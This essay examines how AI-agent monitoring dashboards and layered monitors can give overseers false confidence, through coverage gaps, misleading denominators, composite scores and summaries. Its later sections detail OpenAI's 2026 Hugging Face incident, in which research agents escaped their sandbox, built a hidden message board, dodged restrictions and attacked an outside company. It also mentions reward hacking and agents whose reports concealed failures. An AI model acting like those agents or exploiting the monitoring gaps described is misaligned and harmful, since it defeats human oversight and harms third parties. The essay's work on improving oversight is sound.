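# Monitoring Dashboards and False Confidence in the Oversight of AI Systems

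## What a monitoring dashboard shows and what it can leave out

A monitoring dashboard is a screen that combines counts, summaries and alerts from several sources. A hospital that uses AI to read brain scans might use one to track the software's false alarms and misses from week to week. Companies now also use dashboards to supervise AI agents, systems that take actions, such as editing files or running programs, with little human direction. The person watching the dashboard is an overseer, someone responsible for noticing what an AI system does wrong and acting on it. At a company that uses coding agents, this could be the engineer on duty who can halt them.

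*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitoring dashboard for AI agents. Its charts show how the agents carry out their work, what stage each has reached and how often people have stepped in. The overseer can also ask questions about the data in ordinary language through a language model. The dashboard is meant to let an organisation manage thousands of agents at once.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as deliberate human activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when it creates a risk, so having a person watch a screen is not enough. They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

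Organisations combine their displays because one person cannot read the underlying records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June. Each job also leaves a lot to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks, the inputs it gives them, its plans and its exchanges with other programs. This material arrives quickly and is held in components that can change or disappear.

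Some patterns also appear only across many records. Records of several thousand job applications can show whether hiring software rejects women more often than men, but an overseer who refused all summaries and read single cases would miss such a difference. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something that overseers have to monitor across many decisions.

### From event to judgement

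Suppose a company asks a coding agent to speed up its nightly billing job. The agent lacks permission to read one of the databases. It finds an employee's password in an old configuration file, logs in with it, finishes the job and reports success.

That piece of work, from instruction to finish, is one agent run. During the run, logging software records the agent's commands, the files it opens and perhaps its written reasoning. A monitor, which is a program and often itself an AI model, then checks the record for problems. This one looks for agents using passwords that nobody gave them. If its finding passes a set threshold, the overseer receives an alert such as "agent used an employee's login on the billing server". Another program adds the result to those from every other run that night. The dashboard displays the totals, and in the morning the overseer uses them to judge whether anything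 needs attention.

Real systems can have more steps than this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that run before any human responds: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

Information can be lost at every step, and later steps seldom recover it. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. The billing example mostly concerns availability. By the time the overseer looks at the dashboard, the logging, the monitor and the summary have already determined what there is to detect.

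*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a plan, someone who watches a stream of activity and someone who investigates an incident all see different information. A person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. For example, the manager who agreed to a faster billing job did not approve anything involving passwords and had no reason to think about them.

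### Terms for what the monitoring catches

Seven more terms describe how well the chain works. The examples stay with the billing agent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | What actually happened, established independently of the monitoring system | An investigator checks the database's login history against the employee's holiday dates |
| Coverage | The share of all relevant activity whose records reach a monitor | Coverage drops when the billing server stops forwarding its logs |
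| Denominator | The total against which one calculates a share such as coverage | Every agent run in the company that night, including runs on machines missing from the inventory |
| Recall | The share of real problems in the examined records that the monitor flags | Recall suffers if the monitor overlooks passwords that agents find in old files |
| Proxy measure | Something countable that stands in for what one wants to know | The number of alerts stands in for the number of problems |
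| Calibration | The match between how confident people are and how often they are right | An overseer who is "nearly certain" about every quiet night, and often wrong, has poor calibration |
| Random audit | Close examination of items chosen by chance, including those no monitor flagged | An engineer draws a few of the night's runs by lot and reads them from start to finish |

Coverage and recall can fail separately. For example, a monitor may flag every misused password in the records it examines but receive no records from the billing server, so its good recall is not evidence about what happened on that server.

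The denominator is often the hardest number to get. OpenAI notes that its figures for coding-agent use "cover most, but not all, usage", because the tools its researchers rely on change so quickly. Those figures are about use, but the same difficulty applies to safety monitoring, because a company that cannot count all its agent runs cannot say exactly what share of them it monitors.

Proxy measures are hard to avoid, and people rely on them without much thought. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

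### Four kinds of loss

An overseer can miss a problem because no monitor received a record of it. The activity may not have been logged, or nobody may have sent the log on. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise to 11–13 July and the company's first detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. According to the LessWrong forum post *Do AI models want to be monitored?*, the monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on the affected evaluations. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the researchers in charge of the evaluation received no warning from the company's monitoring. A dashboard that used only those reasoning monitors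 would have looked the same during the break-in as on an uneventful day.

In other cases the monitor receives and examines the record but misses the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included such misses by design. In it, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a "silent" defect that broke one of the stated requirements but passed the automatic checks. Agents can make such misses more likely, because a monitor often has to work from the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose written reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and to others whose reports concealed failures.

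Averages and summaries can hide a problem that the system did detect. For example, the same experiment tested whether a visible failure, in which the checks failed and a comment explained why, made people more careful afterwards. Overall, it seemed to make no difference, since participants caught about two in five silent defects both before and after the visible failure. But the overall rate hid a difference that depended on timing. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after the visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The groups were small (12 and six people) and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty.

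A poor proxy measure can be similarly misleading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one agent in training at OpenAI exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned a reward for completing the task. A count of completed tasks would not distinguish that run from the honest ones.

Finally, the person who decides may not know about a problem that someone else has seen. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain them. An alert followed in June but did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Better routing would help if such an alert went to someone without the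 power to stop the test, but not if the right person read it and carried on, because the fault would then lie in that person's judgement.

The Hugging Face case involved more than one of these losses, and they need different fixes. Running the reasoning monitors on every evaluation would not have helped spread a warning that had reached one team and gone no further.

### A claim that evidence could overturn

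The claim is that overseers are more confident than they should be that they see everything important, and that the combined display contributes to this overconfidence.

The claim that dashboards can give overseers false confidence is stronger than two related claims. The first is that dashboards are incomplete. Every summary is, and the gap does little harm if the overseer knows about it and allows for it. The second is that overseers are inattentive, which has plenty of support. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve, and the complacency that sets in when automation usually works. But inattention and overconfidence can each occur without the other. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment admitted to skipping checks, knew it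 was bad practice and called it "more of a discipline problem". That person was careless but, on this point at least, well calibrated. It is more troubling when an overseer studies every figure on the screen and is still too confident because nothing there shows that runs are missing.

To test the part about confidence, researchers would ask overseers how sure they are that the screen includes every serious problem from a given period, then compare the answers with what a random audit finds or with problems planted beforehand. To test the part about the display, they would give similar groups of overseers the same underlying records, one group on a combined screen and the other on separate screens. If confidence is higher on the combined screen but detection is not, the display is contributing to the overconfidence. If both groups are equally overconfident, something else is the cause. If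 confidence falls along with coverage whenever coverage falls, that would count against the whole claim. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* advises measuring oversight by what people detect and how well they intervene, not by whether an approval button exists, and a test like this fits that advice.

Dissanayake and colleagues come close to the first of these tests. They separate perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they visibly did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Participants failed to resolve the silent defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was almost the same whether they had resolved the defect (4.30) or not (4.12), even though the instructions warned them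 that the checks covered only basic functionality. Seeing their results after the first round did not noticeably improve their calibration in the second.

Participants rated their checking as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect (4.14 on average, against 3.49 on the other tasks), and they had spent nearly twice as long on them. So they seem to have had a fair sense of how hard they had looked, but not of whether any defects remained. Skill also mattered. Self-described advanced programmers resolved 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent, although the groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Any test of a dashboard would have to control for such differences so that they aren't mistaken for effects of the dashboard.

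All this concerns people supervising one agent at a time with the code open in front of them. The closest evidence on the effect of the display itself comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which reports three user studies on how the presentation of an agent's actions affects people's ability to check them. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This fits the claim, but it comes from a better view of a single agent's work, and a screen that merges thousands of runs might raise confidence by more or by less.

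Field tests would need reliable evidence of what working overseers missed, which is still scarce for AI agents. The American military also relied on combined displays and running tallies in the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. One example was Igloo White, a programme that counted destroyed trucks from sensors and pilots' reports. The military's record is useful here because independent evidence later showed what those displays had left out.

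## How AI agents are monitored today, from activity record to alert

### The record of a run

The billing agent that logged in with an employee's password would leave a list of events in time order. Engineers call this list a trace, and they call following an activity this way tracing. The trace holds the messages between the agent and whoever instructs it, the reasoning text the model writes before it acts, its tool calls (such as requests to open a file or run a command), and the output of each call. The call that opened the old configuration file would be one entry, followed by an entry with the file's contents, including the password.

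Companies use GitLab's platform to store, test and release software. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types of event that the platform records, including the start and end of a session (roughly an agent run), the input to the model, the model's response, a failed request and a tool call.

A trace records the agent's requests and the responses it received, but omits most of what happened elsewhere as a result. Lee (2026), in *A Dashboard Shows You the Agent. It Doesn’t Prove the Change*, gives an example from software delivery. The session log may show that an agent started a test, but the result is stored in the testing system, and a third system records which version reached customers. Someone still has to establish that all three records concern the same change. Lee's company sells a product that connects them, though the problem exists regardless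 of who solves it.

Names can differ between records too. In the billing case, the database's own log would show the employee's name, and an investigator would need the agent's trace to learn that the agent, not the employee, had acted. According to *Audit AI events*, GitLab addresses this by attributing an agent's actions to a service account (an account for software) by default and recording the name of the person who started the session in a separate field.

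Some traces omit content by design. For certain automated jobs, GitLab keeps only metadata, such as the status, timing, model and tool names, and not the prompts, responses or tool content. From this record, an overseer could learn that the billing agent opened a file at 2.14 a.m. but not that the file contained a password. One good reason to record less is that prompts and outputs can contain customers' private data.

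### From probe to investigation at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described a fairly simple monitor for its internal coding agents. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), one of the company's own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session after it ended. It checked the agent's tool use and reasoning for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (LLMBase, 2026) put the delay at 30 minutes or less. A monitor with that delay can catch a problem the same night but can't stop an individual command.

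The four automated layers that OpenAI described in October are numbered 0 to 3. Developers usually stack monitors like this to limit cost, since a cheap check can cover every run and the expensive checks can then go to the runs that look worst.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a language model produces each word, it computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that has learned, from labelled examples, which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany a certain kind of behaviour. In its simplest form it calculates

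*score = σ(w · h + b)*

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. Thousands of numbers go in and one comes out, without any explanation of why it is high or low.

Probes suit large volumes because they read activations the model has already computed, which adds little work. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect this behaviour in real time. Their scores measure only reward hacking, so detecting whether an agent misused a password, for example, requires another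 probe or another kind of monitor.

Layer 1 is a reviewing model, which does the same kind of job as the March monitor. It follows written instructions, so its operators can check for a new problem without training a model. They can start with a single question, such as "Did the agent use a password that nobody gave it?" The reviewer reads the text of a run, which may be as long as a book, and returns a verdict, perhaps with a severity level and a few sentences of explanation. This output omits everything the reviewer treated as unimportant.

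Layer 2 is an investigative agent, which can look for information beyond the text a reviewer is given. In the billing case, it might search the job's instructions for permission to use the login, then check whether the employee was on holiday. It would then produce a short case report, which would include little or nothing about the leads it did not follow.

At Layer 3, an automated investigation can cover more than one run. It might check whether other agents had used the same password, and on which machines. Findings from several runs can then be combined into a single incident, which is much easier for a person to handle than many separate warnings. Combining them loses detail, and the incident may be inaccurate if it merges two unrelated problems.

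Such a chain can reduce a large number of runs to a few alerts. In a made-up example, a company has 100,000 agent runs in a night. The probes flag 2,000 of them for the reviewer, the reviewer sends 100 to the investigative agent, and the investigative agent sends ten to the wider investigation, which groups them into three incidents. The engineer on duty hears about only those three incidents. The later layers never read the 98,000 runs that the probes did not flag.

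Misses also add up along the chain. If each of the first three layers passes on 90 percent of the real problems that reach it, about 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) reach the fourth. The chain can therefore lose more than a quarter of the problems even when each layer performs well on its own.

OpenAI uses monitoring as one of several safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside training models to behave well, confining them to closed environments and blocking dangerous actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one source of evidence about a model's behaviour, along with fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses the shortcomings of each.

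### Why some unflagged runs go forward

OpenAI also reportedly sends a random 5 percent of unflagged runs to the later layers. Without this sample, the later layers would receive only runs the earlier layers had flagged, and nobody could tell from the results how much the earlier layers were missing.

In the made-up example, 5 percent of the 98,000 unflagged runs is 4,900. If close examination of those runs finds five real problems, a reasonable estimate for all the unflagged runs is about 100 (5 ÷ 0.05). The estimate is rough, since with so few cases it could easily have come out at 60 or 160. But there would otherwise be no estimate of the problems in unflagged runs, and a sudden rise in it would be a reason to check the probes.

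The random share is much less useful for catching any particular run. If the probes missed one bad run that night, the random sample had a one in 20 chance of including it. With 14 such runs, the chance of including at least one is just over half (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Even then, a human or automated reviewer that misses what the probes miss will clear the same runs, and the sample can't include runs that left no record. OpenAI also tests its monitors in other ways, including audits of current traffic.

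### When a person is paged

A page is an urgent alert that the engineer on duty must answer immediately, even at night. Less serious findings can wait in a queue until working hours, and the threshold for paging determines how often the engineer is woken. OpenAI says it aims for responders to intervene before an incident escalates.

The engineer has to decide whether the finding is real, and that may depend on facts that no log records. For example, the employee may have lent the agent the password and mentioned it to a colleague at lunch. If the finding looks real, the engineer must then decide whether to stop the run. Stopping it could leave the billing job half done and delay thousands of invoices, but letting it continue leaves the agent logged in under someone else's name. The engineer may also cancel the password, save the records before they expire, and wake someone with more authority.

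Engineers usually start from the case report because they don't have time to read the whole trace first. An engineer who doubts the report can open whatever part of the trace the company stored. But engineers receive no report for a run that never triggered a page.

### Dashboards for many agents

Companies that don't build their own layers can buy a ready-made dashboard. According to InfoQ's *GitLab 19.5 Makes Agentic Development a Governed Part of the DevOps Platform* (2026), the release of 15 October put the use and governance of agents at the centre of the platform. Five days later GitLab announced a governance dashboard. According to Lee, it combines sessions from Duo, GitLab's own agent product, with connected sessions from the outside coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. In its summary of the product, on the page of Carter's *GitLab Orbit*, GitLab invites customers to "see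 AI agent activity in one place".

The word "connected" matters, because sessions from the outside agents appear only after the customer sets up their capture. Storage is a separate matter. GitLab's documentation for its record of Duo sessions, still a beta feature, gives these conditions:

- Storage of audit events is off by default. An owner or security manager has to turn it on before the system writes session data to the database.
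- A company that runs its own AI gateway, the server through which agents reach their models, has to set it to forward events. Until then the dashboard records nothing from it.
- An administrator can lock storage on or off for a whole group of projects, and the individual projects cannot override that choice.
- Live streaming of events to another system works even with storage off, so a company may hold a full record somewhere else while the dashboard's own list stays short.

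The storage switch is listed openly in the settings under "Data and privacy", and a company may well want to consider what its prompts contain before it keeps them all. But an overseer who sees few sessions on the page can't conclude that few agents ran until someone has checked the settings.

Each row of the list shows the type of agent, the project, the start time and the number of recorded events, and clicking a row opens its events in order. The number of events mostly measures the length of a run. A run with 400 events may be harmless, and the billing agent could have found and used the password in three events.

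GitLab has since widened what it records. Cornelißen (2026), in *GitLab 19.6*, reports that since 19 November every action an agent takes through GitLab's MCP server creates an audit event, even in the free edition. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. A label on each event distinguishes what a person clicked from what an agent did on that person's behalf. Previously, teams that connected outside agents this way had to rely on each agent's own logs. The new events cover only activity that passes through the server, so work on a developer's laptop has to be recorded elsewhere.

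Other suppliers make similar offers with different limits. In *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026), GitHub promises "full visibility into what your agents are up to" through its audit logs. It also offers a view of cloud agents' sessions over the last 24 hours, so an overseer would need the logs to review older sessions. GitHub is more cautious about its usage statistics, a separate product. Lee reports that it warns customers the figures may undercount and recommends them for following trends, not for exact accounting.

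Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, calls its dashboard "a single place" to oversee its coding assistant and every agent built with its Cortex tools. According to Snowflake's *AI Governance*, the counts cover the last 7, 30 or 90 days, and most measure use, such as active users, invocations and credits billed. Two are more closely related to risk, covering agents that touch sensitive data and agents that lack a governance tag. The dashboard can show that an agent ran 12,000 times in a month, but the conversations and step-by-step traces that show what it did in each run are in a separate monitoring tool. The dashboard also includes only the Cortex agents in the account, not any others the company runs.

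Suppliers also have gaps in their own monitoring. GitLab's developer documentation lists important signals about its agent service that its metrics system does not collect. These include sessions starting, stopping, dropping out or resuming, and a scheduled job clearing stuck sessions. GitLab records some of these events for analysis but does not use them in alerts or dashboards. Such a list is useful because engineers who have read it know what a normal-looking chart could miss.

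### Colours, scores and summaries

Status colours show less detail than any other display. A rule might turn a project green if fewer than 2 percent of its runs fail, amber up to 5 percent and red above that, so the overseer can't tell a failure rate of 0.1 percent from one of 1.9 percent. It is worse if green only means that no alert has arrived, because a server that has stopped sending its logs will stay green. A separate colour for "no data", such as grey, avoids this.

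Progress markers have a similar weakness. GitLab added a summary of an agent's task plan to its session view, such as "2 of 5 completed", so that users don't have to search the activity log. This helps someone waiting for a job to finish, but it doesn't show whether the agent did the tasks correctly, and it would have reached 5 of 5 for the billing agent.

A composite score combines several measures into one number, usually by giving each a weight and adding them up. Suppose a company scores its agents out of 100, with 40 percent of the weight on completed tasks, 30 on passed tests, 20 on compliance with policy and 10 on log coverage:

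| Measure | Weight | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 40% | 95 | 99 |
| Passed tests | 30% | 96 | 99 |
| Compliance with policy | 20% | 98 | 98 |
| Log coverage | 10% | 90 | 40 |
| **Composite score** | | **95.4** | **92.9** |

On Tuesday, more than half of the activity is missing from the logs, and the score has dropped by two and a half points. The other three figures may be wrong too, since they are based on the activity the company could still see. It would be better to leave coverage out of the sum and show it next to the score.

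GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) calls the acceptance rate, which measures how often people accept the AI's work, a weak proxy when used alone, because it leaves out what happens to the code afterwards. It recommends reviewing adoption, quality, risk, repairs and financial return together, and treats a jump in adoption without a corresponding review of risk as a warning sign.

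Summaries written by AI are harder to judge than scores, because the reader does not know the rule that produced them, but they are also hard to do without. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board they had used. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material. In its report, METR called the AI agents that did much of the analysis "often unreliable", and Hall and Thompson write that the investigators still doubted whether one AI was telling them the truth about another.

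Without summaries, the small METR team would realistically have left most of that text unread. But a wrong summary can read as smoothly as a right one. Linking each statement to the entries behind it helps, because an overseer can then check a few. This catches false statements more easily than omissions, which have no link to follow.

### The case for putting everything on one screen

Vendors of combined dashboards base their case on a real change in how software is made. GitLab argues that when AI only suggested lines of code, a developer looked at every line before accepting it. Agents now write and release changes without a person reviewing each step, so a company has to know what an agent is allowed to do and be able to prove what it did. GitLab wants those controls built into the platform where the work happens rather than added later. It says permissions for agents should work like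 permissions for people, with the same rules in every project and a link from each action to the person who asked for it.

Scattered tools make monitoring difficult. Software Engineering Daily's *GitLab and the Evolution of DevSecOps* (2026), an interview with Tim Zallmann, GitLab's vice president of engineering, describes agents that draw on chat, task lists and error reports across a company, with "no shared map" of how these connect and no common controls. Cornelißen says that one central trail on a server is far more useful than logs on individual machines when auditors or a works council ask what the agents have been doing. Snowflake raises questions that nobody can answer by looking at agents one at a time, such as which of them touch sensitive data.

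These arguments are good, even though they come from companies with something to sell. An overseer with six separate logs may never open some of them. Common controls also let the server block a forbidden tool even when nobody is watching, which a display cannot do.

They best support central storage and shared rules, though. Merging the counts is a further step, and it can make a missing source harder to notice. Suppose the billing server normally accounts for 300 of a company's 9,000 nightly runs and then stops sending records. A separate billing screen would be visibly empty, but the merged total would fall only about 3 percent, to 8,700, which staff could mistake for a quiet night. A company can keep one central trail and still show each source separately, with the time of its last record. Lee similarly asks that the person making the decision be able to see when evidence is missing from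 the record.

### What each step can lose

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity record | Everything the agent does | Messages, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs | Effects in other systems; all content, if the log keeps only metadata |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers | A score | The reason for the score; problems of a kind the probe did not learn |
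| Reviewing model | The text of a run | A verdict and a short explanation | Details the reviewer misread or thought harmless |
| Investigative agent | A suspicious run and related records | A case report | Leads the agent did not follow |
| Wider investigation | Findings from several runs | An incident | Differences between the runs it groups together |
| Random share | Unflagged runs that have records | A small sample for closer examination | Most individual problems, since the draw skips 19 runs in 20 |
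| Page to a person | An incident above the threshold | A decision to stop, investigate or carry on | Findings below the threshold; context that nobody wrote down |
| Dashboard | Stored records from connected sources | Lists and totals | Sources that nobody connected; sessions from before someone turned storage on |
| Colour or composite score | Several measures | One colour or number | A sharp fall in one measure; the difference between "no problem" and "no data" |
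| AI-written summary | Long records | A few paragraphs | Whatever the summarising model left out or got wrong |

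## AI activity that the monitors never received

In March 2026 OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the people in charge want. According to Tarre, the unmonitored traffic was less than 0.1 percent of the total and came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and the company was working to include it. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests that the reasoning monitors did not cover. Those tests did not count as internal coding traffic, so they were not part of the missing 0.1 percent.

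### What the 99.9 percent counted

The denominator included only the work that OpenAI's staff gave to coding agents, in either the company's standard deployments or their own setups. It excluded agents doing anything else, such as practising tasks during training or taking tests of their abilities. In the standard deployments, the monitor received the whole conversation. By March, it had run for five months and examined tens of millions of sessions.

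Tarre gives the volume in sessions but the gap as a share of traffic, and "traffic" could mean sessions, requests to a model or the amount of text. The unit matters because one long session can contain more activity than hundreds of short ones.

The percentage also measured only coverage. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed bad behaviour in real traffic. The monitor had scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said this test was easier than real work in several respects.

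METR later estimated that roughly 75 to 94 percent of a different, broader category of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) describes this category as agentic traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 through the Responses API, which programs use to send requests to OpenAI's models. The estimate appeared in October but describes an earlier period. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined the monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July and did not assess the changes that OpenAI was then making.

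| Source of the figure | What it counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal coding traffic | March 2026 | 99.9% monitored |
| METR | Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Up to 21 July 2026 | 99.2% eligible |
| METR | Internal agentic traffic through the Responses API from the strongest models | Up to 21 July 2026 | About 75–94% eligible |

The first and last rows count different things, so the difference between them does not show that monitoring has collapsed since March or that OpenAI's original statement was false. Alongside the wider estimate, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports 99.2 percent for Codex, which is the closest match to the March figure. The uncovered share is at least eight times as large in METR's figure (0.8 percent against less than 0.1), but the two are still hard to compare because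 METR may have defined "coding" differently or used another unit. "Eligible" is also a weaker word than "monitored", since a monitor may fail to examine an eligible session.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after the break-in, is less precise. It says the earlier monitoring covered "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage", which could mean 99.9 percent or much less. It adds that the company had been monitoring many of its most advanced models' reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. But Constantin reports that the monitor METR reviewed did not cover such runs when the review began. The two accounts may refer to different monitoring systems, and an overseer would need to know which one a coverage figure describes.

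### How the denominator changes the answer

The same night's activity can produce very different percentages for monitoring coverage. At a hypothetical company, staff start 6,000 coding runs of ten minutes each, and the monitor receives 5,994 of them. Researchers start another 4,000 runs for training and testing, which last five hours each, and the monitor receives none. The company also runs 90,000 tiny automated jobs, such as sorting incoming emails, and the monitor receives all of them.

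| Denominator | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Coding runs | 5,994 ÷ 6,000 | 99.9% |
| Coding, training and test runs | 5,994 ÷ 10,000 | 59.9% |
| The same runs, measured in hours | 999 ÷ 21,000 | 4.8% |
| All runs, including the tiny jobs | 95,994 ÷ 100,000 | 96.0% |

All four percentages are correct. The first is the most useful to the engineer who maintains the coding monitor, because it shows whether that monitor receives what it should. It is misleading only when someone uses it to answer a wider question, such as whether the company would notice one of its agents attacking another business.

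A wider denominator isn't always better. In the last row, the email jobs bring coverage back up to 96 percent without anyone monitoring additional training or test runs. METR's restriction to strong models avoids some of this problem, since requests to weak models don't affect the estimate.

None of these percentages accounts for risk. After the break-in, OpenAI reran the cybersecurity tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than 100-fold. The July tests had neither those protections nor the reasoning monitors.

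With a difference that large, even a small gap in monitoring can hide a large share of serious problems. If the unmonitored 1 percent of a company's runs are each 100 times as likely to cause a serious problem as the rest, they will cause about half of all its serious problems (1 × 100 against 99 × 1). OpenAI's comparison covered a single set of tests, so it doesn't show that tests in general are 100 times as risky as coding work. Still, it gives overseers a reason to check what kind of work the unmonitored runs were doing before assuming that so few runs pose little risk.

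### Who knew what before the break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Some of the agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, began leaving each other messages in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI's technical report dates the first post on this improvised message board to 12 May. The first staff sighting that the company reports came about two weeks later, around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.

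On 27 June a security tool sent an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a set of tests in which agents try to find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it stopped working. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. The rebuilt store was running by 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed the next day.

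The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the board existed or why messages between the agents mattered.

By 8 July the agents had internet access and a message board again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

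Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool sent an alert about unusual activity involving accounts for the package store. This was almost eight days after an agent first ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July.

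The security tool's alert of 19 July was set off by the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, not by the break-in itself. OpenAI might still have learned the truth without the alert, because Hugging Face's investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's package store in their own records.

### Knowledge that stayed within one team

The leaders who handled the July outage lacked facts that the May team and the staff who answered the June alert already had. OpenAI has published little about why the information did not reach them. In its accounts, it does not say whether the May team reported what it saw, who read the June findings, or whether the July responders could have looked them up. It says only that leaders lacked these facts, so some of their staff may have known more.

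In ExploitGym, agents are supposed to attack software, so an alert about suspicious activity may look like a sign that the test is working. This makes the June advice to let the test continue easier to understand. Someone had to notice that an agent was attacking the company's network instead of its assigned target, and then decide that this was serious enough to stop the run.

The later repair probably made the problem look smaller than it was. An outage is clearly over when the service works again. On 6 July the store was back and the known weakness was closed, but the agents were still looking for ways around their restrictions. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and recognising it can require specialists from several teams.

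The importance of the early signs is easier to see now than it was in June. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account it published on the same day says that they "should have".

OpenAI is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. The rule on restarts might have mattered on 7 July, when the tests resumed before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

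### What the missing monitors might have caught

The tests had some monitoring. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a cybersecurity tool, which checks networks and accounts for suspicious activity. Only the reasoning monitors were missing, so they covered none of these tests, regardless of how much coding work they covered.

Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that something was wrong, which a security tool that monitors only network requests would have to infer. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". Another called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and refused to join in.

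OpenAI later tested what its reasoning monitors would have done. It concluded that the system in use by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The breach began on 11 July, so the page would have come by 10 July, at least nine days before the actual alert.

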